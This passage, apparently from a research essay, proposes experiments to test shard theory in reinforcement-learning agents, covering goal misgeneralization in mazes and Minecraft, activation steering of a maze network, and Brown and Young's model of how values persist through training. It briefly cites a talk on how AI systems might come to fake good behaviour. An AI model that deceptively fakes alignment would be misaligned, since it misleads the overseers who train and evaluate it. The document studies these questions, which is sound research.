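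The corner might still be worth nothing to the agent. To find out, the experimenter replaces the cheese with a grey tile that training never paired with reward. If the agent accepts up to five extra steps to reach the corner instead of the tile, the corner is worth five steps and the cheese should be worth eleven. The experimenter can check this by having the agent choose between the cheese and the tile. If it picks each equally often when the cheese is eleven steps farther away, one set of values explains all three results. If that happens at seven steps, the value of the cheese depends on the alternative.

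An agent that valued only cheese would show no preference between the corner and the tile, and would take the same number of extra steps to reach cheese instead of either. With Brown and Young's rewards, an agent that maximizes reward and knows that only the cheese still brings any should take up to eleven extra steps. Its last move would earn 1 instead of −0.1, a gain of 1.1, and each extra step would lose it 0.1. The agent in the example takes up to eleven extra steps when the alternative is the tile, but only six when it is the corner. The five-step difference is the value it places on the corner.

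Real agents may not fit the model neatly, but a single scale of values can still predict most of their preferences. Brown and Young offered their agents pairs of objects, with 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs, and gave each object one score. The scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73 percent of the held-out pairs.

Two simple habits could produce the same curve, so the experimenter also has to move the walls and check whether the agent finds a new route to each target. Walls can also lengthen the path to the cheese without changing its straight-line distance from the agent, which matters because the maze-solving network responded to that distance too.

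Langosco and colleagues' game of keys and chests comes close to a detour test. The agent got reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels reversed that ratio. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

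The agent thus spent time collecting keys that could bring it nothing, which suggests that it had come to value keys in themselves. But keys were always scarce in training, so an agent that cared only about chests might also have hoarded keys if it had never learned that there could be enough of them.

### Controls for what the agent sees

A choice between two objects reveals a preference only if the agent can see both and can reach either without crossing the other. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. In 102 mazes, leaving out those where the red line blocked the way, it went for the gem 89 percent of the time. Its preference therefore appeared to depend more on colour than on shape.

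In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found a flaw in this comparison. The game shrinks its picture before passing it to the agent, which makes lines invisible about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends, so that the agent could always reach either object without crossing the other. Their setup also cut a training run from about 40 GPU-hours to 40 GPU-minutes, and they trained more than 1,000 agents.

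They measured competence separately from preference. A trained agent took 4 steps on average to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. An agent on its way to a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20 percent of the time, so an agent that chooses one object 80 percent of the time may have no interest in the other.

With these controls, most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many preferred the line and others still preferred the gem, although the agents differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training mazes. Computers store yellow as a mixture of red and green. Some agents had probably learned to find the yellow line by its red component and others by its green one, so their apparent preference for a shape was mostly a preference for a colour channel.

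This complicates any count of proxies, because "yellow" and "line" are the experimenter's categories and the agent may have learned neither. Testing a single agent also cannot establish what a training schedule produces. Of 512 more agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

### An agent with diamonds that still chops wood

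Udell's report also described an observation from Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools from them. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, trained an agent to craft a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of entering a new world. They first trained it to imitate about 70,000 hours of online gameplay videos, then improved it with reinforcement learning. To make the pickaxe, the agent has to chop wood, craft a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, and then mine iron and finally diamond. In ordinary play, an agent that valued only the diamond pickaxe would take the same steps as one that valued each step for its own sake.

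Ramanauskas gave the agent a full stack of diamonds at the start, but it still began by punching trees and crafting basic tools instead of immediately turning the diamonds into pickaxes. Udell took this as evidence for theories that the agent values the steps towards a goal rather than the goal itself, but named two confounds. Udell thought that even without them, the observation would have given only one bit of evidence, which taken literally is a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1.

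One confound is that training had rewarded the intermediate steps. The agent earned 1/8 for each of its first eight logs, 1 for a crafting table, 1 for a wooden pickaxe and so on, up to 8 for each diamond pickaxe. An agent that pursued only reward would also have had a reason to chop wood. Still, all the wood and stone items together earn only 8, as much as one diamond pickaxe. A stack of 64 diamonds is enough for 21 pickaxes, worth 168, so a competent reward-seeker should have made pickaxes as soon as it could.

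The other confound is that the agent was not very competent. It made an iron pickaxe in more than 80 percent of episodes and found diamonds in almost 20 percent, but it crafted a diamond pickaxe in only 2.5 percent. It may not have known what to do with diamonds at the start of a game.

The agent also needed some of the wood, because a diamond pickaxe requires two sticks as well as three diamonds and has to be made at a crafting table, so only the basic tools were superfluous. The agent could have learned to chop trees from the videos, since people usually begin a new Minecraft world that way. The reinforcement learning stage penalized it for departing from what it had learned from them, although the penalty shrank as training went on.

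Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues later showed in *Interpretability in Action* (2024) that a few episodes with this agent can be misleading. They gave it an iron pickaxe and placed it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore worth about 20 times as much reward. It chose the tree the first time and the ore the second. In another test, they gave it enough logs for a crafting table. On the first try, it dropped the logs and went to find trees, but it didn't do this again for more than 500 episodes. In most of the others, it used the logs and carried on with its task.

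A better version of the Minecraft test would give the agent diamonds, sticks and a crafting table, so it needed no wood. The experimenter would first put it in a bare room to check that it could make the pickaxe, then repeat the test with trees in view. If the agent made the pickaxe in the bare room but went to the trees instead when it could see them, an inability to make the pickaxe could not explain the detour.

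The experimenter could deal with the intermediate rewards by continuing training with reward for the diamond pickaxe alone until the agent's behaviour settled. Running the same test on the network as it was before reinforcement learning would show how much of the wood-chopping came from imitation. Using an agent that never saw human play would rule out imitation. According to *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025), DreamerV3 was the first reinforcement learning algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data. Each version of the test would need hundreds of episodes, and each episode takes about 15 minutes of processor time for OpenAI's agent.

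### The objection from weak agents

A reader of Udell's report doubted that such experiments could teach much about shard theory. This reader expected that if the theory is false, it is because smarter agents drop the proxies they learned early in training and aim for something else. Machine-learning researchers already expect weak agents to follow rough proxies. The CoinRun and Minecraft agents might have little capacity to plan, and might just keep following "if this, do that" rules when the situation changes.

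The objection is right about the results shard theory predicts, since finding several proxies in a weak agent would hardly favour the theory over an explanation based on plain heuristics. But shard theory is also meant to explain how present-day agents work. If a weak agent valued only coins after training in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, that would still count against the theory.

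Langosco and colleagues tried to put a number on the difference between pursuing a goal and following a script. They calculated how probable a path $\tau$ is for an agent heading towards some goal, averaged over possible goals, and how probable it is for a device that follows fixed rules, averaged over possible rules. If both kinds are equally likely beforehand, then

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

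On a 20-by-20 grid, they generated paths that led efficiently to the goal's former location, and the method assigned a 99.99 percent probability that these came from an agent. It assigned about 7 percent to paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route. But the devices in this comparison were very simple and reacted only to the type of square in front of them. More elaborate habits could be mistaken for goals, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

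A practical alternative is to require certain skills before the choice test begins. With only one proxy present, the agent should reach it in nearly every new level and take close to the shortest route. When the experimenter blocks that route, the agent should find another, even if it first has to move away from its target. It should take the nearer of two identical targets, since the detour test assumes that it prefers shorter routes. It should also combine familiar actions in an order that training never required, which a fixed script cannot do.

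OpenAI's Minecraft agent, with its 2.5 percent success rate, falls well short of this standard. The CoinRun agent habitually moves right, which hardly tests its ability to plan a route. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents navigated efficiently, but only in five-by-five mazes. A language model could meet the standard more easily, but it would already have learned from human writing what coins and rewards are.

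## Testing whether values switch on and off with context

To test contextual activation, an experimenter can offer an agent the same two objects at the same distances and change only the surroundings. If the agent's values are contextual, its choice should shift towards whichever object brought reward in similar surroundings. The same ranking in all surroundings would count against contextual activation, and so would shifts unrelated to the agent's reward history.

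Brown and Young found a single scale of values in their maze agents, which looks like a stable ranking. But their result doesn't test whether values switch on and off with context, because their mazes contained no cue that had ever changed which object earned a reward.

### The maze-solving network

The most detailed evidence comes from the maze network that Turner's team had recorded forecasts about. Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer, Turner and colleagues examined its internal workings in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. The network has 3.5 million weights in 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over an image. It has no memory and receives an image of the whole maze at every step. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares.

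In training, the agent started in the bottom left corner, opposite the five-by-five block that held the cheese. Reaching the cheese gave a reward of 10 and ended the episode. After 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes, the agent got the cheese almost every time.

The team then tested the agent with cheese anywhere in the maze. From 10,000 random mazes, they kept the 5,239 that had the cheese outside the training block and contained a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner diverge. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these mazes, slightly more often than in the team's first batch. In most of the others it headed for the top right, though in some it reached neither target.

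Three distances predicted the outcome most consistently: the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, the straight-line distance between the same two points, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these was greater. A logistic regression on all three predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4 percent of held-out mazes, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese.

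The distance from the cheese to the corner is the variable most directly relevant to contextual activation. All the agent's reward had come from cheese near that corner, and the agent was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was closer to the corner, even after the regression controlled for how far the agent had to walk. Removing this variable also reduced the accuracy of the predictions the most, to 75.9 percent, whereas removing either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point.

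The evidence that straight-line distance from the decision square has an effect, as Turner had predicted, is weaker than it first appeared. That distance correlates at 0.886 with the number of steps, which makes their effects hard to separate in a regression. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping straight-line distance from the regression did not reduce its accuracy, and Turner later regretted making the effect a headline result. The team also ran the regression on 13 networks whose training blocks ranged from three-by-three to fifteen-by-fifteen. The effect had the expected direction in nine networks, vanished in three and reversed in one. The other two distances had the expected effect in all 13.

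### Editing the network's activations

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers (activations) that roughly maps onto the maze. The team looked through them and found eleven in which the high values moved when the cheese moved.

The researchers tested what these channels do by replacing their activations with those the network had computed for a different maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the agent's most likely move at the decision square 40 percent of the time when the cheese was in a different place, and 11 percent of the time when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the position of the cheese, but they also carry something else.

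The researchers could also steer the agent by changing a single activation. Channel 55 is normally about 0.6 where the cheese is. When they set one of its activations to 5.5, the agent often walked to the matching part of the maze. This worked less well in places far from the route to the top right corner. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must contain other cheese-tracking circuits.

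Another edit made the agent ignore the cheese. The researchers recorded the activations at the start of a maze with and without cheese, and subtracted the difference at every later step. In 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding the difference had almost no effect. The same edit worked in other mazes, but only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. The edit therefore seems to hide cheese at a particular place rather than weaken a general desire for it.

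One commenter suggested that channel 55 might just encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. An agent whose only goal was cheese would also walk to wherever it believed the cheese was, so successful steering does not favour shard theory over the unified-goal account. Turner replied that any motivation must ultimately consist of mechanical parts like this one. Grietzer spoke of motivation because different channels seem to start different cheese-seeking computations, each under slightly different conditions. For example, editing channel 42 affected the agent only in certain parts of the maze.

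The edits help explain why the agent sometimes ignores cheese. The eleven channels also register cheese far from the corner, so the agent probably detects the cheese it ignores there. When the researchers swapped in activations from a maze with cheese far from the training block, the agent tended to ignore that location, just as it tends to ignore real cheese there. Later layers apparently respond less to the same signal when it comes from a part of the maze where cheese never brought reward, which is how contextual activation would appear inside the network.

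*ML Interpretation Shard Theory* raises the possibility that a network is one big circuit, in which every reward adjusts everything and no part corresponds to a separate shard. The maze results count against an extreme version of this. The team made a second edit that drew the agent towards the top right corner, and both this and the cheese-hiding edit worked when applied together. But subtracting the corner edit did not make the agent avoid the corner.

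### How the forecasts fared

The team's forecast about forks far from the corner had failed, and the team had explained the contrary result as a statistical artefact. Its later analysis supported that explanation. The fork's position alone predicted the agent's choice no better than always guessing "cheese".

One reader who answered the detailed questions predicted the results fairly well, giving a 90 percent chance to an effect of the cheese's straight-line distance from the corner, 70 percent to an effect of its straight-line distance from the fork, and only 40 percent to the forecast that failed.

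Turner had a hunch that moving the high activations in channel 55 would move the agent, but he didn't record a forecast before trying it, so the project's most striking result can't count as a successful prediction of shard theory. He did record a 60 percent probability that similar edits would change language models' values without retraining, and he now considers this his most successful prediction. But that prediction is about a technique, and all the rival accounts are compatible with it.

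The question closest to the dispute was about the network's internal goals. Turner had offered readers three options, which were a single objective, several contextual goals, or "something else weirder" than either. Three readers gave the last option 50, 70 and 99 percent. The team concluded that the network has several context-dependent goals, but it also found that the agent often stops well short of the top right corner, a behavior the team had at first dismissed as an exception. The questionnaire had no rule for deciding which option was correct, so readers who chose "weirder" could also say they were right.

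### Shards, habits or one goal pursued badly

The results are hard to reconcile with an agent that competently pursues only cheese. In one maze, the agent was three squares from the cheese and still went to the corner. Going to the corner cannot be its only goal either. Turner pointed out that in training, the agent earned nothing for reaching the top-right block unless it also found the cheese, which could be on any free square of the block.

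A unified-goal theorist could answer that the agent wants only cheese but relies on a crude rule that cheese is found in the upper right. The agent might instead give cheese and the corner fixed values and discount each by its distance. It would then have two proxies but still act as a consistent maximizer, and its choices would vary from maze to maze.

The way to test for fixed values is to look at more than one square per maze. Let $v_c$ and $v_k$ be the values of cheese and corner, $d_c$ and $d_k$ their distances in steps, and $\gamma$ a discount factor slightly below 1. The agent prefers the corner when this ratio is greater than 1:

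$$\frac{v_k\,\gamma^{d_k}}{v_c\,\gamma^{d_c}} = \frac{v_k}{v_c}\,\gamma^{\,d_k-d_c}$$

Each step towards the fork brings the agent one step closer to both targets, so the ratio stays the same. Once the agent turns towards the corner, $d_k$ shrinks and $d_c$ grows. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the ratio rises by about 2 percent per step. An agent with fixed values that picks the corner at the fork should therefore prefer it more strongly with each further step. If it turned back for the cheese, its values could not be fixed.

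This is easy to check in the maze-solving network. The network has no memory, so researchers can put the agent on any square and read off its move probabilities. The team weakly suspected that the agent's priorities change as it moves through a maze, but the team's statistics can't show whether they do because they cover only the choice at the fork.

Even a clear reversal in this network would be weak evidence about other agents. When a commenter asked whether a larger network might learn an explicit path-finding algorithm, Turner answered that this was basically ruled out without a considerable change of architecture, because convolutional networks are poorly suited to search. If so, a unified-goal theorist would not have expected this network to plan for a single goal either, and its failure to do so is little evidence against that account. However, Turner denied that the network was too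 weak for its task. A version with a quarter of the channels per layer also learned to get the cheese every time in training.

The results only slightly favour shard theory over plain heuristics. Every test maze had new walls, yet the agent reached distant cheese in some mazes and the corner in others, which it could not have done with shallow habits such as "turn right at the second fork". Turner had predicted roughly this, that the agent would competently pursue two targets. But the agent's tendency to stop short of the corner looks more like a rough habit than a goal.

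### The DreamerV3 bet

The commenter who asked about path-finding also proposed the DreamerV3 experiment, expecting stronger agents to look less like bundles of shards and more like pure cheese-finders. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), DreamerV3 learns a world model by predicting the reward, the next state and whether the episode will continue. One network chooses actions and another estimates future reward, and both learn from sequences that the world model generates. DreamerV3 does not search through possible plans when it acts.

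Both sides expected DreamerV3 to master the training mazes faster than the original agent. They disagreed about how often it would reach the cheese in the test mazes:

| Score in the test mazes | Commenter | Turner |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 percent | 50 percent probability | "Somewhat surprised" |
| Above 99 percent | About 20 percent probability | "Very surprised" |

If "somewhat surprised" means a 25 percent chance and "very surprised" means a 5 percent chance, a score above 99 percent would favour the commenter's view by 4 to 1, while a score of 90 percent or less would favour Turner's by only 1.5 to 1. The commenter was willing to bet on the experiment or pay a small bounty for it, but no one appears to have published a result.

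A low score would also be hard to interpret. DreamerV3's world model would have been trained only on mazes with cheese near the corner, so in the test mazes it might wrongly predict a reward at the corner. An agent that cared only about reward would then go there by mistake. An experimenter could check for this because DreamerV3 predicts reward explicitly. If the world model predicted reward at the cheese but not at the corner, and the agent still went to the corner, a wrong reward prediction could not explain its choice.

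The commenter also predicted that a slight change in training, such as placing some of the cheese in the bottom right, would produce a pure cheese-finder. Turner doubted this for many slight changes, because even the network trained with a fifteen-by-fifteen block sometimes went to the top right corner instead of the cheese. But he agreed that scattering the cheese over 25 fixed squares throughout the maze might well produce an agent that seeks cheese everywhere.

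A 2025 version of the task, from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, uses mazes of a fixed size with the cheese usually in the top left corner, but places it at random with a probability the experimenter can choose. An experimenter could raise this probability from zero in small steps and record when PPO and DreamerV3 agents stop being drawn to the corner.

### A design with two contexts

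In the cheese mazes, the position of the cheese is part of the option and also part of the context. A cleaner experiment would keep them separate. Brown and Young's small mazes could serve as the basis, with a black ring and a black cross in each maze and a floor that is either blue or orange. One object gives a reward of 1 and the other gives −1, and touching either ends the episode. As before, each step costs 0.1. The experimenter trains four groups of agents, with several random seeds in each:

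| Group | Rewarded object on blue floors | Rewarded object on orange floors |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ring | Cross |
| B | Cross | Ring |
| C | Ring | Ring |
| D | Cross | Cross |

Groups A and B have opposite reward histories, so a built-in preference for one shape can't explain a difference between them. This matters because crosses were especially salient to Brown and Young's networks. Groups C and D show how much floor colour affects the agents when it has never affected reward.

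After successful training, agents in groups A and B will choose different objects on the two floors. This confirms that they have learned the task but doesn't favour any account, because an agent whose single goal is to do whatever is rewarded on its current floor would make the same choices. The accounts' predictions can differ only on floors that training did not include.

An obvious next test is to blend the floor colours. Suppose a group A agent has a blue shard and an orange shard, and each contributes in proportion to its colour. If the floor is a fraction $w$ blue, the log-odds of choosing the ring might be $2w - 2(1-w) = 4w - 2$. The agent would then choose the ring 88 percent of the time on a fully blue floor, 73 percent on a three-quarters blue one, and half the time on an even blend. But an agent with one goal that was unsure which floor it was on could produce the same smooth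 curve. On a new colour, such as green, group C should still prefer the ring and group A may have no clear preference, but each account can explain that result too.

A maze with two floor colours would be more informative. The agent starts in a blue area and sees a ring and a cross in an orange area beyond. Separate doorways lead towards the two objects, and a passage inside the orange area connects the two routes. Training has not settled whether the colour that matters is the one where the agent starts, where it is now, or where the object is. A single-goal agent can see the whole maze, so whichever rule it has learned, it can work out from the start which object will satisfy its goal when it arrives, and it should choose that object and keep to it.

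If a group A agent's values depend on the floor around it, it should head for the ring while it is on blue, pass through the doorway, and then turn towards the cross. If it turns after three steps down the wrong branch and has to retrace them, the detour reduces its reward by 0.6. A group B agent should do the reverse, while agents in groups C and D should walk straight through. If agents in groups C and D also hesitate at the doorway, the two-coloured floor is probably just confusing them.

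The network might respond to the overall colour of the picture rather than to the floor around the agent. To prevent this, every training maze should include a walled-off area of the other colour, varying in size, so that overall colour does not predict reward. Even then, an agent that keeps pursuing the same object might have shards that respond to the floor around that object, so this behaviour would not refute shard theory.

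To distinguish a value tied to a context from a goal of getting whatever is rewarded there, the experimenter has to change which object is rewarded without changing the floor or updating the weights. The agent now needs a memory and must receive its last reward as an input. Its training includes grey-floored mazes in sessions of ten episodes. The experimenter picks the rewarded object at random for each session, so the agent has to try an object and remember whether it was rewarded. On blue and orange floors, the rewards stay fixed throughout training.

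In the test, the experimenter freezes the weights and runs long sessions on blue floors with the rewards reversed. A group A agent that wants whatever is rewarded in the current setting should choose the ring at first, lose reward, and switch to the cross after a few episodes, as it learned to do on grey floors. An agent with a context-bound value for rings should keep choosing the ring. The test is valid only if the agent adapts quickly on grey floors, since otherwise it may keep choosing the ring because it can't learn from its memory.

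A unified-goal theorist could object that blue floors had always been a perfect guide, so a sensible agent might dismiss a few bad outcomes as flukes. This objection weakens as the losses accumulate, so the sessions should be long. If the agent switched quickly, that would be strong evidence against a context-bound value for rings.

An account based on plain heuristics predicts the same persistence and the same turn at the doorway as shard theory. To compare the two accounts, the experimenter would rearrange the walls beyond the doorway in every trial and measure how directly the agent reaches the second object after it turns.

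## Comparing early with late reinforcement

Shard theorists claim that training is path dependent, so two agents that get the same rewards in a different order should end up with different values. An experimenter can test this by training two groups of agents on the same tasks in opposite orders, then offering both groups the same choices. Medical researchers use a similar method, called a crossover design, in which every patient gets both treatments and half get them in reverse order.

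### The crossover design

Suppose agents earn reward for reaching red crosses in some mazes and black crosses in others. One group trains on the red-cross mazes first, and a second group trains on the black-cross mazes first. A third group gets both kinds of maze in random order, which shows what agents learn when neither task comes first. All the agents then choose between red and black objects in new mazes. The experimenter freezes the weights during this test so that the agents can't learn from it.

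Agents may prefer one colour whatever the order, and the comparison has to remove that preference. Let $s_R$ and $s_B$ be the scores that a group's choices imply for red and black objects. The order effect is

$$\Delta = \frac{(s_R - s_B)_{\text{red first}} - (s_R - s_B)_{\text{black first}}}{2}$$

Suppose red leads black by 2 points in the group that learned red first and by 0 in the other group. The average lead of 1 point is a built-in preference for red, and $\Delta$ is also 1. $\Delta$ is positive when agents favour what they learned first and negative when they favour what they learned last.

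Both groups should also earn the same total reward, which is hard to arrange because the total depends on how the agents behave. An agent that already walks to crosses starts earning reward as soon as the crosses change colour, while a new agent wanders for a long time before earning any. If one task is harder to learn from scratch, the order will affect the total. The experimenter could end each stage after a fixed number of rewarded episodes, but then the groups would take different numbers of steps. The safest option is to run both versions and check whether $\Delta$ is the same.

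A negative $\Delta$ straight after the second stage would do little to distinguish the accounts, because neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones (catastrophic forgetting), and every account of values is compatible with this. The experimenter should therefore add a final stage, identical for both groups, in which red and black crosses bring reward equally often, and measure $\Delta$ before and after it.

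Shard theory predicts that $\Delta$ will still be positive after the final stage, because an early value steers the agent during later training and is therefore active when later rewards arrive, so the updates strengthen it. On the reward-pursuit account, $\Delta$ should be close to zero after the final stage, because both objects have just given equal reward. On the unified-goal account, an agent could end up preferring either colour, but each agent should prefer one consistently, so the experimenter has to look at individual agents as well as group averages. The plain-heuristics account is compatible with any value of $\Delta$.

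The opposite view to shard theory's on this point is that training ends in the same place whatever route it takes. *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, an edited talk on how AI systems might come to fake good behaviour, calls this low path dependence and describes it as similar training processes all converging on essentially the same simple solution. Its evidence includes grokking, in which a network learning arithmetic does badly on new problems for a long time and then settles on exactly the right algorithm. As evidence against, it cites copies of the language model BERT that generalized quite differently after further training on the same data. The talk leans slightly towards low path dependence but takes both possibilities seriously.

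The BERT result shows that chance matters in training, but not that order does. If the random seed alone can make agents turn out differently, an experimenter needs many agents per group to detect an effect of order.

### Brown and Young's experiment

Brown and Young have run the largest experiment of this kind. Each training episode takes place in a new eight-by-eight maze, in which each square has a 20 percent chance of being a wall. The rewarded object is a cross, plus, diamond or ring in red, black or blue, which makes 12 possible goals.

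They trained one agent on each of 12 goals for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained every copy for another 3 million steps on a red or black goal. Blue second goals would have been redundant, because the network receives red and blue through separate but equivalent colour channels. The main analysis therefore covered 108 agents, the 12 originals and 96 two-stage agents. Another 190 agents trained in mazes that contained a distractor, an object that brought no reward, for a total of 298.

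For the tests, Brown and Young added a new colour (green) and two new shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond). The resulting 24 objects form the 276 pairs of the choice test described earlier. In each episode, they recorded which object, if either, the agent reached first.

They computed each agent's scores for the objects with the Elo system used to rate chess players. The difference between two objects' scores predicts how often the agent will choose one over the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the rest, excluding near-ties, with the 89.73 percent accuracy mentioned earlier. Training had never shown these agents two rewarded objects at once, so nothing forced their preferences to fit a single scale.

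Averaging the scores of all objects with a given feature shows how much an agent values that feature. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red things, while an agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things and cared only weakly about diamonds. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Agents cared least about black, which was also the colour of the walls.

Values learned early persisted through later training. One agent that had learned to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses valued crosses at the end, but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Early values also persisted on average across the two-stage agents. Brown and Young compared agents whose first goal had a certain feature with agents trained the same way except that a different feature replaced it. The feature's final score was much higher in the first group, even though the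 second goal did not have it.

Existing values also inhibited new ones. An agent that first learned to reach red diamonds and then trained on red crosses came to value red more, but it came to value crosses far less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. Across the agents trained in two stages, a feature shared by both goals gained value, while the second goal's other feature gained much less than it would have if the goals had shared no features.

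The order of the goals mattered when they shared a feature. For example, when two goals had the same colour and only one was a cross, agents often valued crosses much less if the cross came second. Brown and Young saw no strong order effect when the goals had nothing in common.

The experiment includes only a small crossover, in which agents trained on the same two goals in opposite orders. Second goals were never blue, so these opposite histories exist only for pairs drawn from the red and black goals. There are 28 such pairs, and in 16 of them the two goals share a feature. Both stages had the same number of steps, but the experiment did not equalize their reward or give the agents a common final stage.

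### Training as repeated projection

Brown and Young explain these results with a simple model of how values change in training, which they call latent policy gradients. It describes an agent by ten numbers, the latent variables $w$, in place of the network's 4.8 million weights. A list $\phi$ of ones and zeros describes an object, with a one for each feature it has. The object's value to the agent is

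$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

where $S$ is the saliency matrix, which determines how quickly the agent comes to value each feature and how far training on one feature affects its value for another. With one object in the maze, the model's agent reaches it with probability $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$.

Training changes $w$ in whatever direction most improves the objective

$$J = \sigma(v) + \tau\, h(\sigma(v))$$

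The first term is the chance of reaching the goal. In the second, $h$ is the entropy of the outcome, which is greatest when the agent is equally likely to succeed or fail, and $\tau$ sets how much this counts. Without the entropy term, the goal's value would grow for ever. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla_w J = (1 - \tau v)\,\sigma(v)\,(1-\sigma(v))\,S^{T}\phi$$

Every update therefore moves $w$ along the fixed direction $S^T\phi$, and the updates stop when $v$ reaches $1/\tau$. Starting from $w_0$, a stage of training that runs to completion ends at

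$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \phi\cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^{T}\phi\rVert^2}\,S^{T}\phi$$

All the settings of $w$ that give the goal a value of $1/\tau$ form a flat surface, and this formula moves $w$ to the nearest point on it, which is called a projection. Each new stage has a new surface, and the formula projects $w$ onto it from where the last stage ended.

Suppose there are only four features, in the order red, black, cross, ring. Let $S$ be the identity matrix, so the agent learns all features equally fast and never confuses them, and let the target value $1/\tau$ be 2. The agent starts with all its values at zero and trains on red crosses, so $\phi = (1,0,1,0)$ and $\lVert\phi\rVert^2 = 2$. The goal's value has to rise from 0 to 2, so the formula adds $2/2 = 1$ to the values of red and cross, giving $(1,0,1,0)$.

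Next the agent trains on black crosses. It already values these at 1, because it likes crosses, so 1 point is missing. The formula adds $1/2$ each to black and cross, which gives $(1, 0.5, 1.5, 0)$. Training in the opposite order gives $(0.5, 1, 1.5, 0)$.

| Training | Red | Black | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Black crosses only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red crosses, then black crosses | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
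| Black crosses, then red crosses | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Both mixed throughout | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0 |

The third row reproduces all the main findings. Red keeps its value of 1 through a stage without red objects. The shared feature, cross, rises to 1.5. Black reaches only 0.5, half of what it gets from training on black crosses alone, because the agent already likes crosses and so reaches its goal most of the time, which leaves it less to learn. Reversing the order swaps the values of red and black, so $\Delta$ is 0.5. If the second goal is a black ring instead, the two goals share no features and both orders lead to $(1,1,1,1)$.

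Psychologists who study animal learning call this kind of inhibition blocking. An animal that has learned that a tone signals food learns little about a light that later appears with the tone. Brown and Young point out that their model closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model, which explains blocking in much the same way.

The model also predicts that an agent may prefer its old goal to its current one. After the red-then-black sequence, the model's agent values red crosses at 2.5 and black crosses at 2, so it picks the red cross 62 percent of the time, even though the second stage rewarded only black ones. With Brown and Young's fitted parameters instead of these round numbers, the same formula predicts that the agent will choose its first goal 65 percent of the time if that goal was the red cross and 58 percent if it was the black one. The reward-pursuit account gives no reason to expect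 this preference. Brown and Young have released their data, so anyone can check whether the real agents show it.

The model also predicts that order effects fade. If the agent keeps alternating between red and black crosses, each stage halves the difference between its values for the two colors. If both groups in the crossover then train on a mix of the two goals until their values settle, both reach the values in the last row of the table and $\Delta$ falls to zero. The only worked-out model of these results therefore supports the claim that values persist when later training leaves them alone, but not the lasting order effect that shard theorists expect.

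### How much depends on the order

On its own, the persistence of early values shows only that an agent's whole training history matters, so it is not direct evidence of path dependence. An agent trained on blue diamonds and red crosses at the same time would also end up liking blue things and diamonds. To show that order matters, the experimenter needs to train agents on the same content in different orders.

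Brown and Young tested this by fitting several versions of their model to all 298 agents. One version learns only from the last stage, and another treats both stages as simultaneous. The loss in the table measures how far the predicted choice probabilities are from the observed ones, so zero is a perfect match.

| Version of the model | Loss | More frequent choice predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
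| Full model | 0.1513 | 87.71 percent |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.1534 | 87.10 percent |
| Uses the last stage only | 0.2041 | 77.28 percent |
| Random guessing | 0.3679 | – |

Leaving out the first stage makes the predictions much worse, but ignoring the order reduces the full model's improvement over guessing by only about 1 percent. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but account for a fairly small part of the variation in preferences, and that their model may not yet capture the effects properly.

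This comparison probably understates the role of order. Of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors, 48 had goals with nothing in common and 8 had the same goal twice, so order could make little difference to these 56. The version that ignores order could also adjust its 57 parameters to make up for what it leaves out. A fairer comparison fits both versions to one-stage agents, for which they are identical, and then uses them to predict the two-stage agents. The loss is 0.1851 for the full model and 0.2018 for the version that ignores order, a difference of about 9 percent of the improvement over guessing. The most direct comparison would use only the 16 pairs of agents with opposite histories and a shared feature.

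The full model is small and was fitted only to one-stage agents, but it could still predict two-stage agents, so the reinforcement schedule affected values in a regular way in these mazes. This bears on shard theory's most ambitious claim, that designers can use the schedule to shape an agent's values. But the regularity doesn't depend on shards, since any account on which networks learn to approach features that accompany reward could use the same formula.

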